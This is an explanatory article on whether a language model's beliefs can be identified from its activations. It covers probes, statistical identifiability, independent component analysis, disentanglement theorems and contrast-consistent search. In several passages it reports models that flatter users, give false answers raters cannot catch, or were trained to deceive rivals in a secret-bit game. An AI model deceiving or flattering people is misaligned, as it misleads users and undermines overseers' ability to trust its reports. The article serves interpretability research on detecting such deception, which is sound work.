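# Identifying a Model's Beliefs from Its Internals: When Knowledge Can Be Told Apart from Other Consistent Structure

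## What does it mean to identify a belief from a network's activations?

Identifying a model's beliefs from its internals means working out what a language model takes to be true from the numbers it computes. The problem belongs to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Its central question, which comes from statistics, is when observations can determine the value of something that nobody observes directly. The problem matters because a model's statements are an imperfect guide to the information it holds. But many signals inside a model correlate with whether a sentence is true, so a good fit to the truth does not show which of them, if any, is the model's belief.

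### Activations, probes and readouts

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer takes the lists of numbers from the layer below, one list per token, and computes new lists from them. These numbers are the model's activations. A token typically has several thousand activations at each layer, so one can picture the model's state for that token at that layer as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions.

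A readout is any function that turns activations into a truth value or a probability. A probe is a readout fitted to data. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes f_l(x) for the activations at layer l when the model processes the text x, and g for the classifier that maps them to some property z. Most probes are linear, meaning that they multiply each activation by a weight, add the results, and convert the total to a number between 0 and 1. To fit one for truth, a researcher runs, say, a thousand statements through the model, records the activations, and chooses the probe's weights so that its output matches the labels "true" and "false". This leaves the language model unchanged. The probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far along it a statement's activations lie.

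Asking a model what it believes can be unreliable, because training can pull its statements away from what it represents internally. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) gave several reasons for this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions. A chatbot rewarded for engagement may produce compelling falsehoods, and one rewarded for answers people rate highly may give false answers that the raters cannot catch. They also produced a small case on purpose by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before a new one. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, presumably because the model continued the pattern. The worry about raters grows as models take on work that people cannot check. Getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can verify the report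 is called the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

### Four things a readout may track

A probe that separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly may be tracking the truth, the model's belief, someone else's belief, or the answer the model is about to give.

| Situation | Truth | Model's belief | User's belief | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right, and the model is frank | no | no | no | no |
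| The model has the fact wrong | no | yes | no | yes |
| The user has it wrong, and the model corrects them | no | no | yes | no |
| The user has it wrong, and the model flatters them | no | no | yes | yes |

A probe fitted only to conversations like those in the top row could be a readout of any of the four columns. The other rows distinguish the columns, but they are hard to label. A researcher can look up the truth in an atlas, see what the user thinks from the conversation, and read the model's answer, but has no comparable record of the model's belief. The researcher therefore can't just collect and label examples of the model being sincerely mistaken.

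Here, a belief is what the model takes to be true, whether or not it is true. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) posits a latent variable, meaning one that must be inferred because it cannot be observed. This variable, z, is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the model's degree of belief in a proposition, and all the model's relevant actions depend on it. Whether language models have any state that deserves to be called a belief is disputed.

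*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and report its opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so those trials can't determine which of the two a probe learns to detect. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. The probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 is a perfect ranking in reverse. On a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through reward to deceive every rival, a "truth" probe fitted to ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials at the last layer. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still recoverable despite the first probe's score. However, the second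 probe had about twice as many examples, and it may simply read a retained copy of the bit from the prompt, so the result doesn't show whether the model believed or used the truth.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result for the answer column. Probes on a related Gemma model predicted the "True" or "False" that the instructions called for, whether those instructions were truthful, neutral or deceptive. Their accuracy rose from chance in the early layers to a high plateau. For other people's beliefs, *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) fitted linear probes to estimate how likely a belief is from the perspective of a particular agent in a story.

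The hardest separation is between what is true and what the model takes to be true. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) studied cases where the two differ. Four models answered questions about mathematics and film actors, then said in a separate turn whether they thought their answers were correct. Lu examined the cases where this verdict was wrong, which were a minority, such as a model that gives 14 × 14 as 197 and assigns an 86% probability to being correct. A direction was fitted on one subject, using only correct and incorrect labels, and tested on the other. In all eight of these tests, it ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers the model rejected. A probe trained on truth labels can therefore track the model's self-assessment. This is indirect evidence about belief, because the self-assessment is itself an answer to a question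 and the cases come from a selected subset of confident verdicts.

### Identifiability

Statisticians describe this problem using the concept of identifiability. A statistical model assigns to each value θ of an unknown parameter a probability distribution P_θ over possible observations. The parameter is identifiable if different values always give different distributions, that is, if P_θ = P_θ′ implies θ = θ′. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) traces the term to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 separated the errors that come from finite samples from the limits that remain even with infinitely many observations.

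A small example shows the difference. Let x be a draw from a normal distribution with mean a + b and variance 1, where a and b are unknown. After n independent draws, the log-likelihood (the measure of how well a pair of values fits the data) is

−½ Σ (xᵢ − (a + b))² + constant.

The distribution of the draws depends on a and b only through their sum. The average of n draws estimates that sum with a standard error of 1/√n, so ten thousand draws give it to within about 0.01. But a = 1 and b = 2 give exactly the same distribution as a = 0 and b = 3, or any other pair that sums to 3. So only the sum is identifiable, no matter how many draws we have.

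All the pairs with the same sum form an equivalence class, a set of candidates that fit the evidence equally well. Here the class is a line in the plane, and the data determine only the line. Statisticians call this identification up to an equivalence class, and sometimes it is enough. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019), for instance, proves that under certain assumptions one can recover a set of latent variables up to multiplication by an invertible matrix and a constant shift. Such a matrix may be harmless to someone who only wants a good compressed description of the data, but it may be a problem for someone looking for beliefs, because it can mix the model's belief with the user's.

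A case closer to belief involves a hidden yes-or-no variable that an observer sees only through a noisy copy. *Observational nonidentifiability, generalized likelihood and free energy* (2020) shows that even an infinite record of the copy determines only the product of two quantities, one for how often the hidden variable is "yes" and one for how reliable the copy is. For example, the copy will read "yes" 70% of the time if the hidden variable is "yes" in 90% of cases and the copy is right 75% of the time, but also if the hidden variable is "yes" in 75% of cases and the copy is right 90% of the time.

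Assumptions can shrink the class of candidates consistent with the observations. Suppose we observe only that a + b = 3. If we assume that b lies between 0 and 1, then a lies between 2 and 3; if we assume that b = 0, then a = 3. Basse and Bojinov call the set of values still compatible with the observations the identification region, and they separate assumptions that data could refute from those it could not. The assumption b = 0 is irrefutable because it rules out no distribution of the observed data. Only the assumption singles out a = 3 from the other values consistent with the sum. The rule "the belief is the direction along which activations vary most" is also irrefutable, because some direction varies most in any set of activations (barring ties).

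Priors in Bayesian statistics work in a similar way, and they can hide the fact that the data don't determine the answer. In *discussion on identifiability and bayesian inference* (2022), a blog thread among statisticians, one reader works through a regression whose slope is the sum of two unknowns, each with a standard normal prior. Applied to the example above, this approach gives an estimate of a that settles at half the sum, with a variance that falls from 1 to ½ and no further, however much data arrives. The procedure returns a definite number, but the halving comes from the symmetry of the prior.

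### The question for a network

Unlike an observer of x, who never sees a or b, an observer of a neural network can measure every activation exactly, for any input, as often as they like. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) counts this full access, along with the freedom to intervene at will, as an advantage that interpretability has over other sciences. But the observer still does not know which function of the activations is the belief.

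Basse and Bojinov's general definition of identifiability applies here because it does not require a probability model. It requires a set of possible cases, a map from each case to what one observes, and a map from each case to what one wants to know, the target. The target is identifiable if any two cases with the same observations also have the same target. For a network, a case is the network together with one readout designated as its belief. If two cases share all their activations and differ only in the designated readout, the belief cannot be identified from the activations, and running more text through the network will not help.

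Four items are enough to describe any proposed method: a set of candidate readouts, such as all linear probes at layer 20; a list of constraints that a belief must satisfy, such as giving opposite answers to a statement and its negation; a kind of evidence, which may be unlabelled activations, truth labels, the results of interventions, or behaviour; and the number of candidates that survive. A method identifies the belief when one candidate survives, or when the survivors differ only in ways that do not matter. *Dead Salmons* presents a closely related scheme for explanations of networks in general, and recommends that when several explanations fit equally well, researchers report the whole class rather than one arbitrary member. It also notes that when at least one candidate fits perfectly, querying the network further can only remove survivors, while admitting more kinds of candidate can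 only add them.

Jayabahu's experiments include two linear probes for the secret bit in Llama-3.1-8B, which was instructed to deceive rivals. One probe was fitted under the same system prompt as the test, the other under a different prompt. Both were right on every held-out ally trial, so a researcher could not have used the ally data to decide which to trust. On the same rival trials, however, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

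### Other ways for a probe to mislead

A probe can perform poorly or mislead for reasons other than non-identifiability, and the remedies differ. *Dead Salmons* distinguishes non-identifiability from estimation error, from a class of explanations too limited to fit the system, and from a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made about it.

Too little data is the most familiar of these. Suppose a probe is fitted to 1,000 statements, each with an activation vector of 4,096 entries. Adding any vector orthogonal to all 1,000 activations to the probe's weights leaves every score unchanged, and such vectors form a space of at least 3,096 dimensions. The resulting probes may disagree badly on new statements. More statements of the same kind usually rule out these alternatives, whereas more ally trials would never have separated the true bit from the prescribed answer. The distinction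 between too little data and non-identifiability is not always this clear. *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations* (2021) discusses parameters that are identifiable under the classical definition but still cannot be learned from the data. If every pair of observations has the same correlation, one long run contains only a single draw of the component they share, and the effect of that component looks the same as a different mean.

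A probe can also be too weak. In the secret-bit game, the truth is the "exclusive or" of two other features, the prescribed answer and whether the speaker is a rival. The bit equals the prescribed answer for an ally and its opposite for a rival. If a network stored only those two features, a linear probe could not compute the truth from them, even though together they determine it. A more flexible probe would find it, but *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) points out that larger probes may learn the task themselves, in which case a high score reflects the probe more than the model. Belinkov describes Hewitt and Liang's check for this, which subtracts the probe's accuracy on randomly assigned labels from its accuracy on the real ones. Linear probes tend to do well by this measure and non-linear probes poorly.

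Being able to decode information from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it, or even that training put it there. The "dead salmon" of the paper's title was a fish that neuroscientists placed in a brain scanner in 2009 and showed photographs of people in social situations. An uncorrected statistical analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The paper reports a similar result with BERT, an older language model, after setting its weights at random. A simple probe on its activations for 300 film reviews still predicted better than chance whether a review was positive, though nobody would say that this network had opinions about the films. Belinkov makes the general point that a probe reveals a correlation between activations and a property, and that probing does not take into account the task the model was performing.

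### Finding a variable and naming it

Even if all of this goes well and exactly one readout survives, we have only found a variable, meaning that we have singled out a function. To name the variable, we still have to establish what that function stands for.

Finding consistent structure can fall short of identifying a belief by as little as one bit. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues proposed, looks for a readout that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation, but it does not determine which of the readout's two sides means "yes". For their evaluation they tried both and kept the more accurate one, though they also describe how sentences joined by "and" could settle the question in principle.

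A wrong name can be harder to notice than a wrong sign. Jayabahu stresses that aliasing concerns the meaning of a score, not the numerical solution. The fitting procedure may have a unique best answer even though the labels can't establish whether that answer is a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe. Lu's directions are stable enough to carry over from arithmetic to film actors, which many researchers would take as a sign that they had found what they were looking for, but what carries over most reliably is the model's assessment of itself. Conversely, adding rival trials with truth labels in the secret-bit game rules out the prescribed answer as a name for the probe, yet many slightly different directions would still fit. One labelled example is enough to fix a sign, but to choose between "what the model believes" and "what the user believes" as the name of a readout, a researcher needs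 cases in which the two differ and a way of knowing that they do.

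## Why can unlabelled data not single out a hidden variable in general?

Unlabelled activations are the easiest evidence to collect about a model's internals, because nobody has to mark which sentences are true. Statisticians have long studied whether such data can single out a hidden variable, and the answer depends on what one assumes. The usual assumption is that the hidden variables are independent, meaning that knowing the value of one does not help predict the others. An example with two variables is enough to show what this assumption achieves and where it fails.

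### Two variables and a rotation

Let s₁ and s₂ be independent standard normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

u = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

Each has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Uncorrelated variables that are jointly normal are also independent, so u and v are again two independent standard normals. The joint density of s₁ and s₂,

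(1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2),

shows why. It depends only on the distance from the origin, so the cloud of data points is round and looks the same after any turn. Nobody could tell from the data, however much there was, whether the original variables were s₁ and s₂ or u and v.

The two answers are quite different. The correlation between u and s₁ is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so u shares only half its variance with s₁. If a positive s₁ meant "yes", reading the sign of u instead would give the right answer three times out of four. The same argument holds for a rotation by any angle θ, not just 45 degrees. The resulting variable has a correlation of cos θ with s₁, so the candidates range from s₁ itself to a variable unrelated to it.

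Statisticians met this problem in factor analysis, which explains measured variables by hidden ones, and they call it the indeterminacy of factor rotation. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain it by counting equations and unknowns. A normal distribution over n variables is fully described by its means and its n(n + 1)/2 variances and covariances. The matrix that mixes n hidden variables into n observed ones has n² entries. With ten variables, the variances and covariances give 55 equations for 100 unknowns. The difference, 45, is the number of angles needed to describe a rotation in ten dimensions.

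Now let s₁ and s₂ be independent fair coin flips with values +1 and −1, and apply the same rotation. The four possible pairs of values (s₁, s₂) are equally likely.

| s₁ | s₂ | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0 | √2 |
| +1 | −1 | √2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −√2 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −√2 |

The product uv is 0 in every row, so u and v are still uncorrelated. But they are no longer independent, because v must be 0 whenever u is √2. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) uses a scaled-down version of these four points to show that uncorrelated variables can be dependent. Assuming independence therefore rules out this rotation, although it could not rule out rotations of the normal variables. At most other angles, u takes four different values, each of which determines v. Only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees keep the pair independent, and those just swap the variables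 or flip their signs.

### When linear mixing can be undone

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method based on this observation. Hyvärinen and Oja introduce it with the example of two people talking in a room with two microphones. Each recording is a weighted sum of the two voices, x = As, where x holds the recordings, s the voices and A the unknown weights. The task is to recover s from x alone.

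The analyst first transforms the recordings so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, which requires only their covariances. The voices then differ from the transformed recordings only by a rotation, perhaps with a reflection, so the analyst looks for the rotation that makes the outputs independent.

Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof that this works, and with two variables it takes only a few lines. Suppose the outputs u and v are a rotation of the sources by an angle θ, and write c = cos θ and k = sin θ. Then s₁ = cu + kv and s₂ = −ku + cv, and if p₁ and p₂ are the densities of the sources, the log-density of the outputs is

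log p₁(cu + kv) + log p₂(−ku + cv).

If u and v are independent, this must also equal a function of u plus a function of v, so its derivative with respect to both u and v must be zero:

ck [(log p₁)″(s₁) − (log p₂)″(s₂)] = 0.

If ck = 0, then θ is a multiple of 90 degrees and the outputs are the sources. Otherwise the two second derivatives must be equal at every point. Since s₁ and s₂ vary separately, both derivatives must then be constant, and only a Gaussian (normal) density has a log with a constant second derivative. A true mixture of two sources can therefore pass the independence test only if both are Gaussian.

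This proof assumes smooth densities, so it doesn't cover coin flips, but the general theorem does. Comon's *Independent component analysis, A new concept?* (1994), which set out the method, made the result widely known. The result requires that at most one source be Gaussian. It rests on a theorem from the 1950s, in which Darmois and Skitovich proved that two linear combinations of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that enters both is Gaussian. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) summarises that theorem. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, note that the "at most one Gaussian" condition is right only when there are no more sources than observed variables, and they derive a different criterion for when there are more.

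In practice, an algorithm can look for the rotation whose outputs are least Gaussian. By the central limit theorem, sums of independent variables tend to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so unmixing tends to make the outputs less Gaussian. One measure of this is kurtosis, which for a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of y⁴ minus 3. A Gaussian has kurtosis 0 and a fair ±1 coin has −2. If two independent coins are rotated by θ, each output has kurtosis −2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which is −1 at 45 degrees and returns to −2 only at multiples of 90 degrees. For two Gaussian sources, the kurtosis is 0 at every angle, so it can't identify the right rotation.

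Even when all this works, the recordings don't determine the order, sign or scale of the sources. They stay the same if we multiply one voice by −3 and divide its column of A by −3, or if we swap the voices along with their columns. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, adds that we can move a constant between a source and an overall offset, and shows that under suitable assumptions there are no further ambiguities.

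These remaining ambiguities hardly matter for voices, because a listener can tell who is speaking, but they would matter a good deal for beliefs, because nothing in the method's output would show which component is the model's belief or which end of it means "true". The independence assumption is also doubtful. A competent model and a competent user are both right most of the time, so their beliefs usually agree. Two balanced yes-or-no variables that agree in 90% of cases have a correlation of 0.8, and a method that requires independent components can't return both.

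### When the mixing is nonlinear

A neural network is not a linear mixture, so the natural generalisation is x = f(s), where f is any smooth, invertible function. Some of the ambiguity this adds is harmless. If s₁ and s₂ are independent, so are s₁³ and s₂³, and a stretched variable still carries the same information. But some functions mix the sources thoroughly and still produce independent results.

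Darmois gave the construction in 1952. Given any two continuous observed variables, define

y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁) and y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

If x₁ is a person's height and x₂ their weight, then y₁ is their height percentile and y₂ is their weight percentile among people of exactly the same height. Height and weight are strongly related, but y₁ and y₂ are independent, because within every height group the weight percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1. No information is lost, since the height and weight can be recovered from the two percentiles. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, describe the version for n variables, which conditions each variable on all the ones before it. They also note that it yields independent variables even when the true sources were dependent.

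We could just as well have started with weight and then taken the height percentile among people of the same weight. That gives another independent pair, and so does starting with body mass index or any other smooth combination of height and weight. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that any observed variable could count as an independent component if independence is the only criterion.

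The same thing can happen with two beliefs. Suppose that x₁ is the user's confidence in a statement and x₂ is the model's, both scaled to be standard normal, with a correlation of 0.6. Darmois's construction starting from x₁ gives two components. One is the user's confidence, and the other is the percentile of (x₂ − 0.6x₁)/0.8, which is the part of the model's confidence that the user's does not predict. Starting from x₂ instead gives the model's confidence and the part of the user's that it does not predict. The components are independent in both pairs, so independence gives no basis for choosing the pair that contains the model's belief.

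The same problem arises with yes-or-no variables. If s₁ and s₂ are independent fair coins with values ±1, their product s₁s₂ is also a fair coin, and it is independent of each of them separately. So s₁ and s₁s₂ are as good a pair of independent components as s₁ and s₂. The secret bit, the listener's role and the prescribed answer in Jayabahu's game are related in the same way. If bits and roles are balanced, any two of the three are independent, so we can't tell from independence which two are basic.

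Hyvärinen and Pajunen slightly generalised Darmois's construction in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis: Existence and Uniqueness Results* (1999). Hyvärinen notes in *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, that they found the solution to be highly non-unique when the data have no structure in time, and proposed an identifiable version that strongly restricts the nonlinearity. Structure in time, or an extra observed variable such as a class label, can also restore identifiability.

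### Locatello and colleagues' theorem and experiment

Machine-learning researchers returned to the problem under the name "disentanglement", which means learning a representation in which each coordinate corresponds to one underlying factor of the data, such as an object's position in an image. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

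Their theorem applies to two or more independent hidden variables z that have a probability density. For any such z, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z almost everywhere. Suppose a method has found a representation that matches z perfectly. The same data could have come from the hidden variables f(z), with the rest of the generating process adjusted to undo f, and the representation would be completely mixed up relative to f(z). A method that receives only the data can't distinguish these two cases.

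The proof combines the percentile trick with the rotation. It first replaces each coordinate of z with its percentile, and then each percentile with the matching value of a standard normal variable. The cloud of points is now round, so rotating it doesn't change its distribution. The proof rotates it with a matrix that has no zero entries, which mixes all the coordinates. Reversing the first two replacements then restores the original distribution.

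For example, let z₁ and z₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and take the point (0.9, 0.5). The standard normal values at these percentiles are 1.28 and 0. A 45-degree rotation turns them into 0.91 and 0.91, and converting back to percentiles gives (0.82, 0.82). If z₁ drops to 0.5 and z₂ stays the same, the result is (0.5, 0.5), so changing one hidden variable has changed both new ones. Linear ICA could have separated z₁ and z₂ because uniform variables are not Gaussian. This no longer helps once nonlinear functions are allowed, because a nonlinear function can make the variables Gaussian before rotating them.

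Locatello and colleagues also tested existing methods in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images, with six settings of the main hyperparameter and 50 random seeds for each. All the methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers (ten here) and reconstructs the image from them. The hyperparameter controlled how strongly each method pushed its representation towards the desired form. The researchers knew the true factors behind the images, so they could score how well each model had separated them.

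The choice of method explained on average only 37% of the variance in these scores. Method and hyperparameter setting together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. In many cases, a lucky seed was enough for a run with a bad setting to outscore one with a good setting.

Some models were good, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without labels. Quantities computed from unlabelled data, such as the reconstruction error, showed no clear relation to the disentanglement scores. Settings chosen with labels on one data set were of little use on another. When the researchers kept the same data set and measure of disentanglement and changed only the seed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9% when the measure also changed, which is not much better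 than chance.

The experimental result doesn't follow from the theorem, because the theorem allows a method to succeed if its built-in preferences happen to suit the data. The experiment shows that six methods of that period did not reliably have such preferences when tested on images that the researchers describe as toy-like.

### From data distributions to trained networks

These theorems concern the hidden variables behind a distribution of data. They apply most directly to a method that treats a model's activations as a cloud of points, allows any smooth readout, and accepts any set of readouts that are independent of one another. Such a method can't identify a belief. The theorems don't automatically cover methods that allow only linear readouts or that require something other than independence, which need separate analysis.

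In a trained network, we can also inspect the weights. Suppose two activations are the independent standard normals s₁ and s₂, and the next layer computes its answer from s₁ alone. We can't distinguish s₁ from the rotated variable u using the distribution of the activations, but we can using the weights, because the layer puts a weight of 1 on s₁ and 0 on s₂. Rewriting the activations in rotated coordinates would change the weight matrix, but the layer's answer would still depend on the same direction. So when two candidates fit the data equally well, we may still be able to distinguish them by looking at the computation.

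This doesn't solve the problem. The weights show that the layer reads s₁, but s₁ might be the user's opinion, which the layer uses to produce an answer that matches it. The weights describe how text becomes activations and how activations become an answer, but they don't identify which variable is a belief. To identify a belief from the computation, a researcher has to specify what a belief would do in it and then show that only one candidate does that.

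*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes identifiability in interpretability as only a conceptual analogy so far, because the field has not yet formulated its questions as explicit problems of statistical inference. Locatello and colleagues' theorem therefore does not prove that nobody can find a model's beliefs. But anyone who proposes a method that uses only unlabelled activations still needs to state the assumption that excludes the alternatives.

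### Does inductive bias make up for the gap?

A common reply is that real data and real networks are not arbitrary, so a suitable inductive bias can select among solutions that fit the data equally well. An inductive bias is a preference, built into a method, for some solutions over others. Locatello and colleagues accept this reply, writing that their theorem does not make disentanglement impossible in practice, since real processes may have structure that a method can exploit. But the bias must both narrow the set of solutions and favour ones that match how the data arose.

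Gresele and colleagues propose a condition on the mixing function, motivated by the example of a party where nobody chose the speakers' positions to suit the microphones or one another. The condition requires that, at every point, the directions in which the different sources move the observations are at right angles. This excludes a large class of the known counterexamples, and adding the condition to a standard training objective improved the recovery of the sources in their experiments. It is still an assumption, and one would need a separate reason to think that a language model combines its own belief and the user's in this way.

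There is some direct evidence from language models. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, note that disentanglement research learns a representation from scratch, whereas interpretability tries to explain an already trained network. They generated sentences with four known properties (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area) and ran them through two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They then fitted sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to rewrite activations as a long list of features, with only a few active at a time.

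Simple classifiers could recover the properties almost perfectly from these features. Most features responded to only one property, but a property was usually spread over several features, and a probe generally needed about ten before its performance levelled off. So the autoencoders identified the properties up to a linear transformation, but not up to order and sign. Performance varied considerably with the type of autoencoder. Probes fitted with labels did clearly better than any of the autoencoders unless two properties were almost perfectly correlated in the training data.

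This is much better than the worst case the theorem allows, and it supports the view that inductive bias helps recover hidden variables. But Mueller and colleagues could measure how well it worked only because they had labels for tense and sentiment. Locatello and colleagues likewise needed the true factors to identify their good runs, and a sound engineer can check the separated voices by listening to them. A researcher who uses an inductive bias to choose among candidate beliefs has no such check in the cases that matter most, where the model, the user and the truth disagree.

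## Does the consistency of a statement with its negation pick out knowledge?

If a model believes that cats are mammals, it should disbelieve that they are not. Burns and colleagues used this idea to build contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for beliefs in unlabelled activations. They argued that a representation of truth must be consistent across negation, and that few other features in a language model are likely to be. Identification depends on the second claim, because a condition that many features meet can't single out one of them.

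### How contrast-consistent search works

The method starts from a list of yes-or-no questions. For each question q, the researcher writes a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer. For "Are cats mammals?", the text x⁺ ends in "Yes" and the text x⁻ ends in "No". The researcher runs both texts through the model and records one layer's activations at the last token of each, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

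One obvious difference between the two sets of activations is that one set comes from texts ending in "Yes". To remove it, the researcher subtracts from each activation the mean of its own set:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻.

A linear probe then turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1,

p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

which is meant to be the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the weights θ and the constant b to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

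[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by returning 0.5 for every text, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises hedging. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a confidence loss of 0.25 per pair, while 0.95 and 0.05 give only 0.0025. The confidence loss would also be useless alone, because a probe could bring it to zero by calling every text false.

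To answer a question, the researcher averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which both estimate the probability of "yes", and checks whether the result is above 0.5.

A probe for truth and a probe for falsehood have the same loss, because reversing the signs of θ and b replaces every output p with 1 − p. If the outputs for a pair were 0.95 and 0.05, they become 0.05 and 0.95, and the loss doesn't change. Burns and colleagues used the test labels to choose between the two probes, but one could choose without labels by using sentences joined by "and". If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false sentence. The side where the probe puts this sentence must be the false side, provided that the model can evaluate such sentences.

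### The results in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, encyclopedia topics, story endings and common-sense questions. They balanced the labels so that each answer was correct half the time. They compared CCS with calibrated zero-shot answering, which chooses between the two answers using the probabilities the model assigned to them, with the threshold adjusted so that both answers come up equally often. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

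On the remaining five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot answering and 83.7% for a probe fitted with the correct labels. So CCS recovered a good deal of information about the right answers without labels, slightly more than the models' own answers contained.

Other results suggested that CCS did more than read off the answer the model was about to give. The series of wrongly answered questions that cut UnifiedQA's own accuracy by 9.5 points did not reduce the accuracy of CCS, which was 83.8% with the series and 82.1% without it. But Burns and colleagues found that a series of correctly answered questions affected the models similarly, so the drop may have come from the unusual input rather than from the model imitating mistakes it knew to be mistakes. Clearer evidence came from DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in masked words. Burns and colleagues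 gave it Amazon reviews with nothing masked and with the label in the middle of the text, so its outputs at the end of the text should have carried little information. CCS still classified 93.7% of the reviews correctly, compared with 71.6% for a method based on the outputs.

Probes also transferred between tasks. Training on Amazon reviews alone gave an average accuracy of 71.8% across the datasets, about the same as training on each dataset separately. Burns and colleagues concluded that models may have a representation of truth that does not depend on the task, and that CCS may approximately find it.

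### Two theorems about the loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the loss does not favour knowledge over any other way of dividing questions into two groups.

**Theorem 1.** For any function h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, there is a probe with zero CCS loss that answers every question q with h(q).

To prove this, let p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The two outputs add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. The probe answers the question with the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is ½[h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))] = h(q). The loss is a sum of squares and can't be negative, so no probe can have a lower loss.

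A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, but the same thing happens with less extreme values. The table compares a probe that answers four questions correctly with one that follows an arbitrary labelling. Each probe's cells show its output for the "Yes" text, then for the "No" text.

| Question | True answer | Truth probe | Arbitrary answer | Arbitrary probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a cat a mammal? | yes | 0.95, 0.05 | yes | 0.95, 0.05 |
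| Is Paris in Italy? | no | 0.05, 0.95 | yes | 0.95, 0.05 |
| Is 7 a prime number? | yes | 0.95, 0.05 | no | 0.05, 0.95 |
| Is the Sun a planet? | no | 0.05, 0.95 | no | 0.05, 0.95 |

In every cell the outputs add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0.05, so both probes have a loss of 0² + 0.05² = 0.0025 per pair, even though the arbitrary probe gets half the questions wrong. All 16 ways to label four questions achieve this loss, as would all 2⁶⁰⁰ ways to label 600 questions.

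The second theorem extends this to probes with any outputs. It requires a small correction to the loss. The original confidence term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, and Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for that, so they replaced it with

min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}².

**Theorem 2.** For any probe p and any labelling g of the questions, there is a probe p′ that has the same corrected loss as p and answers every question q with g(q).

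The proof constructs p′ one question at a time. Where p already gives the answer g(q), leave its outputs alone. Where it doesn't, replace both outputs with 1 minus their value. The difference inside the consistency loss then becomes

(1 − p(x⁺)) − p(x⁻) = −[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))],

which has the same square. The four numbers in the confidence loss only change places, so their minimum is the same. The average used to answer the question changes from p̃ to 1 − p̃, which reverses the answer. (The exception is a tie at exactly 0.5, which the proof overlooks.)

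The correction matters when the outputs don't add up to 1. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.3 have an original loss of 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, while the reversed outputs, 0.1 and 0.7, have an original loss of 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. The corrected loss is 0.05 for both pairs.

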